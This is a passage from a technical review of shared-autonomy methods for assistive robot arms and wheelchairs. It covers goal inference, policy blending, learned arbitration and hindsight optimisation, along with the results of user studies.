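The assistance can still influence the inferred goal, because the state $x_t$ depends on where the assistance has moved the hand. Under Javdani and colleagues' cost function, staying close to an object raises the probability that it is the goal, even if the system brought the hand there. If a person pauses to work out what the arm is doing, the system could wrongly infer that they have reached their goal.

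### A goal that is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals, even if none of them fits. Suppose the person is reaching for a jar, but the designer listed only a cup and a bowl, with equal prior probabilities. The person's movements have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the goal is the cup and 1 in 10,000 if it is the bowl. Both explanations are poor, but the cup is ten times better, so its probability is 0.91. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, but this would not reveal the error, since the gap is also large, at 0.82.

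Zurek and colleagues moved a simulated arm along an ideal path to a goal that was missing from the system's list, and the probability assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A rule that ties assistance to this probability would have left the user with no control.

Their solution is to stop treating $\beta$ as fixed and estimate it separately for each goal:

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + W_g)}$$

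Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in an action and $\lambda$ is a constant. $W_g$ is the extra cost of the person's movement if $g$ is their goal. It equals the cost of the movement so far plus the cost of the best way to finish it, minus the cost of the best movement from the start. If $W_g$ is high for every goal, every $\hat\beta_g$ is low, so the system treats its list of goals as incomplete and leaves the person in control.

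Eleven people tested the method with a simulated arm and a keyboard. It did about as well as ordinary blending when the goal was on the system's list. When the goal was missing, participants used less effort and made smaller errors than with ordinary blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, as expected, since the system mostly left control to them. The participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task, from which the system learned a cost function to add to its list. This reduced their effort on later attempts.

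Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that when an operator's inputs are extremely noisy, the method might treat a familiar goal as a new one. The system could therefore withdraw help from people with severe motor impairments, who may need it most.

### Building the list from the scene

A system can also make its own list of possible goals. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) did this with a depth camera on the robot's wrist. One program counts the objects in view, another divides the measured points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. "Zero-shot" means that the system needs no demonstrations or training for the particular scene.

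Its goal inference is simpler than the Bayesian kind. Each object gets a score

$$c(g) = 0.3\,(u \cdot a_g) + 0.7\,e^{-d_g}$$

where $a_g$ is a unit step towards the object, $u$ is the person's input and $d_g$ is the distance to the object. The score has no memory, so a change of mind causes no long lag. But distance has more than twice the weight of the person's input, and any movement towards an object raises its score, whoever caused it. That lets the self-confirmation trap back in.

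Eighteen people compared the camera system with direct teleoperation and with a version that relied on a fixed list of objects. When the list was complete, the camera system was faster than direct teleoperation and stayed within a 10.5% margin of the fixed-list version's time. In another task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and only those two were on the list. The fixed-list version kept pulling the arm towards them while people tried to steer past. On a seven-point scale, average frustration was 5.28 with the fixed list, 2.11 with the camera system and 1.61 with direct teleoperation. Belsare and colleagues designed this task to be easy by hand and hard for a system with the wrong list, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

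The camera detects objects without needing a fixed list of them, but it doesn't identify what a person could do with them. Belsare and colleagues also specified in advance where objects could be put down.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text, to list plausible pairs of a skill and an object, such as pouring into a pan. The system then gives the model recent images of the person's steering and has it pick one pair from the list. It makes several of these selection calls in parallel and treats agreement among them as a measure of confidence. If enough of them agree, the system asks the person to accept or refuse the choice by pressing a key. If the person accepts, the robot carries out the step alone.

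The main gain comes from common sense about objects. In one test, a person steered a jar of pasta past a box of sweetener on the way to a pan. CASPER predicted that the person wanted to pour the pasta into the pan, while methods that followed the gripper's movement predicted the box because the gripper was getting closer to it.

Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER for three multi-step tasks, such as fetching a toy and taking it to another room. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, against 76.4% with direct teleoperation and 45.0% with a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method was fairly weak, since it used only the gripper's distance to each object and ignored the joystick. However, a version that used joystick inputs and modeled the user as noisily rational was about as accurate on average on recorded data, so the missing inputs probably don't explain most of the gap with CASPER.

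CASPER has only eight skills, and it cannot represent a goal such as following a particular path or moving in a certain style.

### Goals as particles

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines an open list of goals with Bayesian updating. It uses a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden with a set of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". The person's inputs change the weights, and a language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes. A fixed list is the special case in which the goals are proposed only once, at the start.

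The language model receives a written description of the scene and the goals the person has already completed or rejected. Many calls run in parallel, each proposing one action and one object, and the software groups proposals that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it uses an estimate from statistics called Good-Turing coverage:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of groups with only one proposal. $\hat C$ estimates the chance that the next proposal would fall into an existing group. The software stops when $\hat C$ reaches 0.95 and drops goals that came up only once.

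Suppose 12 of the language model's first 20 proposals are to pick up the sponge, 7 are to open the oven and 1 is to push the microwave. Coverage is $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$, so the software stops collecting proposals and drops the microwave. The sponge starts with a weight of 12/19, or 0.63, and the oven with 7/19, or 0.37.

The joystick then changes these weights through an alignment score. If $a_g$ is the movement the system would make to help with goal $g$, then

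$$P(u \mid x, g) \propto \exp\big[\beta\,(\cos(u, a_g) + 1)\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the person pushes in exactly the direction of the assisting movement, 0 at a right angle and −1 in the opposite direction. If the assisting movements for the sponge and the oven point 60 degrees apart and the person pushes exactly in the sponge's direction, the cosines are 1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, that push is $e^{0.5}$ times as likely if the goal is the sponge as if it is the oven, the same ratio as in the cup-and-bowl example. Two such pushes raise the probability of the sponge from 0.63 to 0.82.

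Assistance begins when a goal's weight passes 0.8, and no goal's weight can rise above 0.95. During assistance, the system's movement gets a blending weight of only 0.1, so the person can easily overrule it. The person always controls the gripper. If the cosine is negative for every goal, the system selects none and gives the person full control. The language model's next proposals take this into account.

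These safeguards have gaps. Coverage measures whether the language model has run out of new suggestions, but the model can run out without having suggested the person's goal. A negative cosine means the person is pushing more than 90 degrees away from a goal, so the check would miss someone reaching for an unlisted object right next to a listed one, as in Belsare and colleagues' trick task.

Fu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people from a university campus, whose average age was 22. Each used a joystick to do household tasks in three scenes with four kinds of control: direct teleoperation, the particle filter, CASPER and SAPS. SAPS, developed by Zhou and colleagues, blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained model. For the first two scenes, the particle filter and CASPER started with the same library of relevant skills, and SAPS had extra training on the tasks. For the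 third scene, none of the three had this preparation. SAPS users also stated their goal aloud, an advantage the particle filter did not have.

Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred direct teleoperation. With the particle filter, people spent less time with their hands on the controls than in direct teleoperation, but their success rate and total time were similar. In the first two scenes, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a lower total time than CASPER and SAPS, and it identified goals more accurately than CASPER. Users complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

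In the third scene, the system had to write its own skills as program code and improve them from the person's corrections. People reached a 100% success rate by their third attempt. But they repeated the tasks only with the particle filter, so some of that improvement may have come from practice. Fu and colleagues ran CASPER on a different AI model from the one Liu and colleagues had used, so the comparison with it needs some care. Markers on the objects made them easier to identify than they would be in a normal kitchen.

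### Prediction without a list

In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recordings of robot tasks to describe both the current action and the wider "mission" it serves in free text, instead of choosing from a list of candidates. The distinction matters because someone who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate or hand it to a person.

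Each description's score was its similarity in meaning to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while the best of six untrained or general models reached 0.581 and 0.564. The trained model's averages fell to 0.726 and 0.717 on actions and missions whose descriptions never appeared in the training data.

The model scored 0.776 at the start of an action, before the person had moved, and 0.855 for actions near the end. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from the scene and the person's earlier actions, and little comes from the current movement. In Bayesian terms, it has a very good prior, $p(g)$. That should work well when people do the usual thing, but someone with an unusual goal, such as putting the sponge in the microwave, still has to show it through their inputs.

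Jia and colleagues also tested the model on a real robot arm, using five tasks with five trials of each. The operator began each task by hand, and a second model finished it using the predicted mission as its instruction. Operators spent 34.6% less time steering with Jia and colleagues' model than with GPT-4o making the predictions, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The model does not give calibrated confidence estimates, so there is no reliable number to compare with a threshold like 0.8. In the trials, the operator had to approve each predicted mission before the second model took over.

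## Blending the person's command with the machine's

Once a system has identified a likely goal, it needs a rule for how far to act on it. The simplest rule is a weighted average of the person's command and the system's. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) gave this rule a general form called policy blending, and *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) expanded on it. At every moment, the software picks the most probable goal, computes the movement $u_a$ it would make towards that goal, and executes $u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_a$, where $u_h$ is the person's input and the blending weight $\alpha$ is again the system's share.

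If the system has the right target and the person's command is 10 cm off, averaging the two commands equally (a weight of 0.5) cuts the error to 5 cm, so the person can steer half as accurately for the same result. If the system has the wrong target, the same averaging moves the hand halfway towards it.

### Setting the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the weight should depend on how good the prediction is. One measure of confidence is the probability of the predicted goal. A cruder one uses the distance $d$ to that goal:

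$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Confidence is zero beyond the distance $D$. If $D$ is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the object and 0.75 at 10 cm. In the experiment, $d$ was measured from the pose of the person's own arm, which the robot could not move. With a joystick, $d$ would normally be measured from the robot's hand, so the self-confirmation trap returns.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) lists other factors that designers have tied the weight to: contact force, nearby obstacles, and the operator's recent performance, training and trust. It warns that the controller can work against the person if the weight ignores what they intend.

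Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, combine three signals. $S$ measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, $C$ is the confidence of the robot's learned policy, and $M$ is the size of the person's push, from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha = f(S,M)\,f(C,M), \qquad f(w,M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}}$$

With perfect agreement and full confidence, the robot's share of control is 0.91 when the person pushes gently, at 0.2. The share falls to 0.25 at a push of 0.5 and is practically zero at 0.8, so the person can take over by pushing harder. The software computes separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and averages each new weight with the previous one so that control doesn't shift abruptly.

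### Older methods as special cases

Several older methods are blends with a particular choice of $\alpha$ and $u_a$. In an automatic takeover, $\alpha$ is 0 until some trigger, such as coming close to the object, and then jumps to 1. In obstacle avoidance with a potential field, $u_a$ is the movement that the repulsive force would produce, and $\alpha$ stays constant.

For a virtual fixture, $u_a$ is the person's own command with the sideways part removed. If $v_\parallel$ is the part of the command along the path and $v_\perp$ the part across it, then

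$$(1-\alpha)(v_\parallel + v_\perp) + \alpha\,v_\parallel = v_\parallel + (1-\alpha)\,v_\perp$$

This is the guiding fixture of the 1990s, which multiplies sideways motion by $1-\alpha$. A fixture that keeps a fifth of the sideways motion has a blending weight of $\alpha = 0.8$.

A physical limit can take the same form. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) describes a remotely controlled robot that opens the doors of unsecured furniture, where the contact can carry only a limited force. If the person commands a pull of 10 newtons and the limit is 8, the weight is $(10-8)/10 = 0.2$, which reduces the pull to 8 newtons. The weight is zero when the commanded pull is below the limit.

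A formula this general predicts little by itself, since nearly everything depends on how the designer chooses $\alpha$ and $u_a$. But Dragan and Srinivasa proved one general property, that a person steering a blend can always find an input that gets a stuck robot moving again. The exceptions are perverse systems that either cancel every possible input exactly or keep full control and hold still whatever the person does.

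### When people wanted more help

To find out how much help people want, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students pick up objects with a robot that followed the movements of their arms. Each trial had two objects on the table, and the goal was the farther one. The researchers told the system the goal in half the trials, and in the other half it assumed the goal was the nearer object until the person's arm came closer to the correct one. Some objects were easy to reach, while others were at the limit of the interface's range.

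Each student tried two kinds of blending on every type of task. In the timid mode the weight rose with confidence but levelled off below 1. In the aggressive mode the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but only because the experiment was designed to make the system predict wrongly so often. Every student was faster with aggressive help when the prediction was right and the task was hard, while timid help was significantly faster when the prediction was wrong.

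Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the system is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Farhadi and colleagues' cursor predictor still exceeded that error rate a quarter of the way along the path but was well below it by halfway. The threshold may well not apply to that task, but if it does, an aggressive system should wait until at least a quarter of the way through a movement before helping.

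The students mostly preferred the faster mode. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's short account of the same experiment, reports that all of them favoured aggressive help on hard tasks with a correct prediction and timid help when the prediction was wrong. On easy tasks with a correct prediction they were split, and some chose the slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in aggressive mode without realising that they had lost control. After seeing a mistake, students said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

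This may explain why earlier studies had different results. People had preferred autonomy for a difficult motion-planning problem in simulation and manual control for simpler grasping. But eight students are too few to confirm this, and the interaction between difficulty, correctness and aggressiveness was not statistically significant ($p = 0.11$).

Aggressive help also made the students' goals harder to predict, because the students moved less precisely when the robot was mostly in control. But when the robot took over wrongly, the students tended to regain control, because they pushed back hard and the system's confidence fell.

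### Two safe routes and a collision

Averaging can fail even if the person and the system both have good plans. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar. The person steers for a point 0.4 m to the left of the pillar's centre, at −0.4, and the system steers for a point 0.4 m to the right, at +0.4. Either route is safe. With equal weights, the result is

$$0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$$

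and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

Other weights don't help much. The chair passes at $0.8\alpha - 0.4$, so if it hits the pillar anywhere between −0.25 and +0.25, every weight from about 0.19 to 0.81 causes a collision. Only weights that give one side nearly all the control are safe. A weight that rises smoothly with confidence would have to pass through the whole dangerous range, even though that design sounds cautious.

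Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, turned this problem into a theorem. Trautman treats the person's path $h$ and the system's path $f$ as uncertain, and looks for the most probable pair:

$$p(h, f \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(h-f)^2}{2\gamma}\right) p(h)\, p(f)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the system's prediction of the person's path, and $p(f)$ is high for paths that are safe and efficient. The exponential term is larger when $h$ and $f$ agree more closely, and a small $\gamma$ keeps the system's path close to the person's.

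Blending turns out to be exactly right in one case. If the system takes the person's command literally and $p(f)$ is a single bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the best path is a weighted average with

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \sigma^2}$$

Unlike most hand-tuned rules, this gives the weight a meaning. The system's share grows when its plan is precise and shrinks when agreement with the person matters more.

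At the pillar, however, $p(f)$ has two peaks, one for each side. Trautman proved that if either the person's or the system's distribution has more than one peak, averaging the best path from each is in general suboptimal, whatever the measure of agreement. "Optimal" here means most probable under the joint model, so the proof doesn't cover cases where the model of the person is wrong. Averaging can still give the best answer if the two highest peaks are close together.

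Trautman's alternative keeps all the safe routes and uses the person's command to choose among them. Suppose the system gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. The person is steering left, so the left route keeps its 0.4. The right route is 0.8 m from the person's path, and if the agreement term at that distance is 0.018, its score falls to 0.6 × 0.018, or about 0.011, so the system helps the person go left. If the person were heading straight for the pillar, the same calculation would favour one of the two safe routes.

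Trautman also objects that policy blending counts the person's input twice, once to predict the goal and again in the average. The objection is statistically fair, but the second use gives the person direct influence over the robot, which is a reason to keep it even if it adds no new evidence.

The paper reports no experiments. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later built a practical version for wheelchairs, reasoning that linear blending offers no theoretical guarantee of safety. They tested it with people driving in simulation.

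### The case for a simple average

Predicting the goal doesn't solve the pillar problem, because both routes may lead to the same door. The case for blending is mostly practical. A designer has one number to tune, the calculation takes almost no time, and a person's push has an immediate effect whenever $\alpha$ is below 1.

Letting the person's input affect the robot's movement immediately may matter a good deal. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* examined a design without this immediate effect, in which the input only changes the system's belief about the person's goal and the system chooses every movement. In open space, the robot heads for an invisible point, the average of the goal locations weighted by their probabilities, and the person can move that point only by changing the probabilities. If the robot is outside the region that the goals enclose, it moves towards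 that region whatever the person does. The paper likens this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggests that this indirect control may be why people dislike assistance that leaves out their raw input.

If $\alpha$ depends on a belief that keeps accumulating evidence, blending also lags after the person changes their mind. According to the same analysis, multiplying the old log-probabilities by a number $k$ below 1 at each step can limit this lag. With $k = 0.9$, a person who has pushed towards a cup for any length of time needs only about seven equally strong pushes towards a bowl to bring the belief back to even. The paper derives this result mathematically and does not test it on users.

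Farhadi and colleagues argue that continuous blending is also less jarring and more predictable than switching. Smith and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They collected human corrections to train robots, and compared blending with giving the person full control during each correction. Blending made changes of control 57% smoother. The 14 novices collected data faster with blending, but their ratings of the two methods did not differ.

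A designer can also blend the two commands without an explicit weight. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) uses movement primitives, stored motions that pull the robot back towards their course after a disturbance. The person's input acts as the disturbance, and the robot's gradual recovery blends the two commands.

### Learning when to yield

Nobody has found one good hand-written rule for $\alpha$, so researchers have tried learning it. In an early example, *Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls* (Goil, Derry and Argall, 2013), a wheelchair learned from demonstrations how much a driving task varies.

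*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) addresses the pillar problem almost directly. Its system computes a movement towards every possible goal and checks whether these movements point in different directions. If they do, the robot is at a decision point, and training rewards the system for matching the person's command. If the movements agree, or one goal is clearly the most likely, training rewards the system for matching the movement it computed towards the true goal, which the software looks up after the trial. The system loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

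The trained system let the person lead in choosing a way round the obstacle, took more control when beside it, gave control back so the person could choose an object, and then helped with the grasp. Over 60 simulated trials, it succeeded 49 times with 2 collisions. Direct control succeeded 42 times with 8 collisions, and a version trained without the disagreement signal succeeded 40 times with 14 collisions.

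No real people took part, and the gain over direct control came entirely from simulated users who steered straight at the goal or misjudged its position. For users who were merely noisy, the success rates were equal. The method could also miss a decision point, because it compares only one movement per goal. If the movements for all the goals go right around the pillar, they agree, and the system learns to take over from someone who is going left.

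Farhadi and colleagues' system, BRACE, learns the weight and the belief together. A neural network receives the state, the probability of each goal and the distances to obstacles, and outputs the weight $\alpha$. Its training reward favours progress and help near a likely goal, and penalises collisions, early help and high values of $\alpha$. The result of each trial also adjusts the goal-inference module so that its belief leads to better assistance.

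Using the whole belief, rather than only the likeliest goal, helps when different goals call for different amounts of help. Suppose the best weight is 0.8 for a goal with probability 0.6 and 0.3 for a goal with probability 0.4, and the loss is the squared distance from the best weight. Choosing 0.8 for the likelier goal gives an expected loss of 0.10, while a compromise of 0.6 gives 0.06. Farhadi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the best weight falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as obstacles leave less room. The effect of obstacles follows fairly directly from their assumption that help is worth more in tight spaces. They also assume a smooth utility with a single peak around the best weight, but in the pillar example the middle weights are the worst.

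Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor around obstacles with a game controller. The comparison included two earlier learned assistants, DQN and IDA, and a mode in which people set the weight themselves:

| Control | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| Weight set by the person | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
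| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

The weight BRACE gave to the machine's command averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the person's goal became clearer. People rated BRACE highly, but this may be partly because the screen showed them the system's current guess at their goal and how much it was helping.

In a simulated task where simulated users had to place a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, DQN 74% and IDA 68%. The best evidence for joint training is that success rose from 81.5% with a frozen, pretrained belief to 94.9% when the same belief was trained further along with the weight. One possible drawback is that when a belief is trained partly for control, a probability of 0.8 may no longer mean that the system is right 80% of the time.

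BRACE depends on a separate expert policy to supply $u_a$, although it succeeded 90.5% of the time with an expert that alone succeeded only 63.1% of the time. It still averages the two commands, and its weight on $u_a$ rose above 0.8 near obstacles and in narrow passages. At the pillar, a weight of 0.85 would avoid the collision, but only by overruling a person whose own route was safe.

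## Helping before the goal is known

Policy blending predicts a likely goal before helping, a design called predict-then-act. On a crowded table, a clear prediction can come too late. If three cups stand close together, a person's steering shows which one they want only in the last few centimetres, after they have moved the robot's hand across the table without help. Most of that path is the same for all three cups, so the robot could have moved along it before knowing which one the person wanted.

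In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell turned this observation into a method. Kris Hauser's related 2013 system planned for all the likely goals together, but its fast calculation relied on costs that grow with squared distance. The newer method works with any cost function whose cost-to-go can be computed.

### The goal as a hidden state

The method treats assistance as the partially observable decision process introduced earlier, with the person's goal as the hidden state and their inputs as the observations that update the belief $b$. If $J_g(\pi, x)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $x$ when the goal is $g$, the best the system can do is

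$$V^*(b,x) = \min_\pi \sum_g b(g)\, J_g(\pi, x)$$

While the goal is unknown, the robot has to use one policy for every possible goal. The policy can respond to later inputs, but as long as the person's inputs would look the same for two cups, the robot has to act the same way whichever cup the person wants.

The cost of a step combines the person's own cost $C_g$ with a penalty $\|a - D(u)\|^2$, where $D(u)$ is the movement the joystick would produce without help. The joystick input $u$ is an observation, and observations don't normally affect costs in this kind of model. Javdani and colleagues included the penalty because earlier studies suggested that people like to keep control.

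Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a moving arm because the system would have to plan for every belief it might hold after every possible series of pushes. *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017) notes that even the approximate solvers of the time took several seconds to choose one continuous movement, while the arm needed a new one fifty times a second.

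### Swapping the minimum and the average

Hindsight optimisation, which AI researchers also call QMDP, makes the problem manageable by swapping the minimum and the average over goals:

$$\sum_g b(g) \min_\pi J_g(\pi, x) = \sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x)$$

Each goal now gets its own best policy, as if the system knew the answer. This can only lower the cost. For any single policy $\pi$ and any goal $g$, $J_g(\pi,x)$ is at least $V_g(x)$. Averaging over the belief preserves the inequality, and it holds for every policy, including the best one. So

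$$\sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x) \;\le\; V^*(b,x)$$

and the approximation is a lower bound on the true cost.

The robot still has to choose its next movement without knowing the goal, so the system makes the swap one step later. It scores each action $a$ as if the goal will become known immediately afterwards, and picks the action with the lowest score:

$$Q(b,x,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then acting perfectly for goal $g$. In the following example, a robot can go left, forward or right, and the person wants either A or B:

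| Action | Cost if A | Cost if B | Average at 50:50 | Average at 80:20 for A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 7 | 11 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Right | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10.2 |

At even odds, forward has the lowest expected cost, although it is not the best action for either goal. If $p$ is the probability of A, left is better than forward only when $7p + 11(1-p) < 8$, which means $p > 0.75$. A system that acted on the more likely goal would go left at $p = 0.51$, at an expected cost of 8.96, compared with 8 for forward. If the system instead waited for a confident prediction, it would give no help in the meantime.

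The method never acts to gather information, because the same formula treats the goal as known after one step. Suppose it gives two routes forward a score of 8 each. On the first, the person's next push will reveal the goal, while on the second, the pushes for A and B will look alike for some time. The second route's true score is worse, and an exact planner might accept a small detour to avoid it.

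### What the arm does

Over one short step, a movement $a$ changes the cost-to-go for goal $g$ by roughly $\nabla V_g(x) \cdot a$. Adding the penalty for departing from the joystick and minimising the sum gives

$$a = D(u) - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g b(g)\, \nabla V_g(x)$$

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes the result as the sum of two velocity commands. The first is the person's command at full strength, and the second combines movements towards each goal, weighted by the goal's probability.

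With Javdani and colleagues' hand-written cost function, all distant goals pull equally hard. If two equally likely cups lie 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead, the sideways pulls cancel and the forward pulls add up to 87% of full strength, so the arm starts moving before the person touches the stick. If the hand is directly between the cups, the pulls cancel completely and the arm stays still until the person pushes the stick.

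There are usually several ways to grasp an object, and Javdani and colleagues give the example of a ball with 16. They proved that if movements have predictable results, the cost-to-go for the object is the lowest cost-to-go among its grasps. The system can therefore compute the cost-to-go for each grasp separately, which keeps the calculation fast.

To compute $Q_g$, they also assumed that the person would stop steering after the current step and leave the rest to the robot. This does not fit well with the goal inference, which assumes that the person steers as if the robot were not helping. But it means the planner does not have to predict the person's future inputs, so errors in the model of the person harm the plan less.

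### When the next push is enough

The system can reasonably ignore the value of gathering information because a person with a joystick supplies information constantly. Javdani and colleagues also expected people to be frustrated if the system asked them questions, or moved against their wishes to see how they would react.

Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, gave this intuition a proof. They considered two goals and $n$ possible actions, with a noisily rational person. Let $r_{\min}$ be the extra cost of the least bad wrong action and $r_{\max}$ that of the worst. Once $r_{\min}$ is large enough for the system to follow the person's best input whenever it occurs, the expected extra cost is at most

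$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1 + e^{r_{\min}}/(n-1)}$$

With five actions and a penalty of 5 for every mistake, the bound is 0.13. With a penalty of 8, it falls to 0.01, because the person becomes much less likely to push the wrong way, and this outweighs the larger penalty for each mistake. The proof does not cover people who steer randomly or are mistaken about what to do.

It also fails when the controls stop people from showing what they want. Suppose two goals are far to the right, one higher than the other. The best movement soon becomes diagonal, up or down depending on the goal, but a joystick that moves one axis at a time can't command it. A sensible person keeps pushing right, so the system can't tell which goal they want when knowing would help.

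Aronson and Admoni tested whether eye gaze helps in such a task. Twelve people at home steered a laboratory robot arm over the internet to pick up one of two cups. When the system used both joystick and gaze, it made a prediction from gaze within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials, and those trials were shorter than trials with the joystick alone. In 17 trials it made no prediction from gaze. Over all trials, adding gaze to the joystick made no significant difference, and gaze alone was slower. The researchers sorted the trials by prediction time afterwards, so the trials with early predictions may have been shorter partly because those participants planned their movements better.

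Other systems do seek information. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) describes a system that moves to places where the person's input will reveal more about the goal, and weighs this against progress towards the goal. Gopinath and Argall's less intrusive system selects the joystick mode in which the person's own next movement will best distinguish between the possible goals. Their eight subjects needed significantly fewer button presses, and the benefit was larger with more limited controls and harder tasks.

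### Grasping: faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimisation with policy blending in a grasping task. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Both methods inferred the goal in the same way. Blending gave more help as the hand neared an object, whereas hindsight optimisation helped from the start.

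People were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending ($p = 0.006$) and used less joystick input ($p = 0.021$). They noticed the gain in speed but felt less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation. When rating how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither of these differences was statistically significant, so the study provides only weak evidence of a preference for blending.

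The researchers had expected the faster method to be more popular, as it had been in some earlier work. One participant learned to work faster with it but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Another disliked it at first and came to prefer it slightly. Nobody had told the participants how either method worked, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the discomfort.

The joystick records suggest another cause. One person who preferred hindsight optimisation never steered along one of the three axes in any trial with it, because the arm always handled that direction. A person who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance, apparently to reach the object by a different route from the one the cost function favoured. This would have happened even if the system had known the goal. That person was still faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending.

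### Feeding: help with the tedious part

The feeding study recruited 23 people and also tested direct control and full autonomy. Hindsight optimisation beat blending on success, time, joystick input and participants' rankings. Javdani reports that hindsight optimisation took 18.5 seconds on average, while blending took 29.4 seconds just to reach its confidence threshold. Blending was below that threshold 69% of the time.

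The reason is that people had to turn the fork as well as move it to spear a bite, and turning it meant switching joystick modes several times. Every bite needed much the same rotation, so hindsight optimisation could start turning the fork at once. Blending didn't help until the person's steering showed which bite they wanted, which was usually after they had finished turning the fork. Participants said the early help was the most useful.

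In the grasping task, the hand needed little rotation, and blending reached its confidence threshold in time to provide it. This may be why people resented losing control in that task and accepted it in the feeding task. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and blending's poor result was partly due to its threshold. A lower threshold would have provided help sooner, at the risk of more wrong guesses.

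In the feeding study, full autonomy was faster still, but people's ratings of it varied widely, and the complaint about the marshmallow was about this method. The results therefore do not show that people will always give up more control for more speed.

### Gift-wrapping: fewer collisions, slower work

The same planning method can help a person and a robot work side by side. In a third study, with 28 participants, a person wrapped boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The robot could start towards a box that the person probably didn't want, without knowing exactly which one the person would take next.

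Javdani compared three ways of controlling the robot. One followed a fixed order and ignored the person. A predict-then-act method waited for a confident prediction and then committed to a box. Hindsight optimisation kept updating its belief and changed course as needed. The ratings and times cover 26 people:

| Robot's method | Robot's time | Total time | Runs with a collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
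| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimisation | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

The study counted any gap of less than 8 cm as a collision. The predict-then-act robot spent 0.44% of the time in collision and the hindsight robot none, a significant difference. People also stood idle for 0.46 seconds with hindsight optimisation, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed order.

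People finished their part in about the same time under all three methods, but the whole job took significantly longer with hindsight optimisation because the robot kept replanning. Collisions lowered people's ratings, while the choice of method made no clear difference by itself. Five extra seconds may be acceptable for a robot working near someone's hands, though the participants showed no sign of preferring the careful robot.

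### If the goal changes

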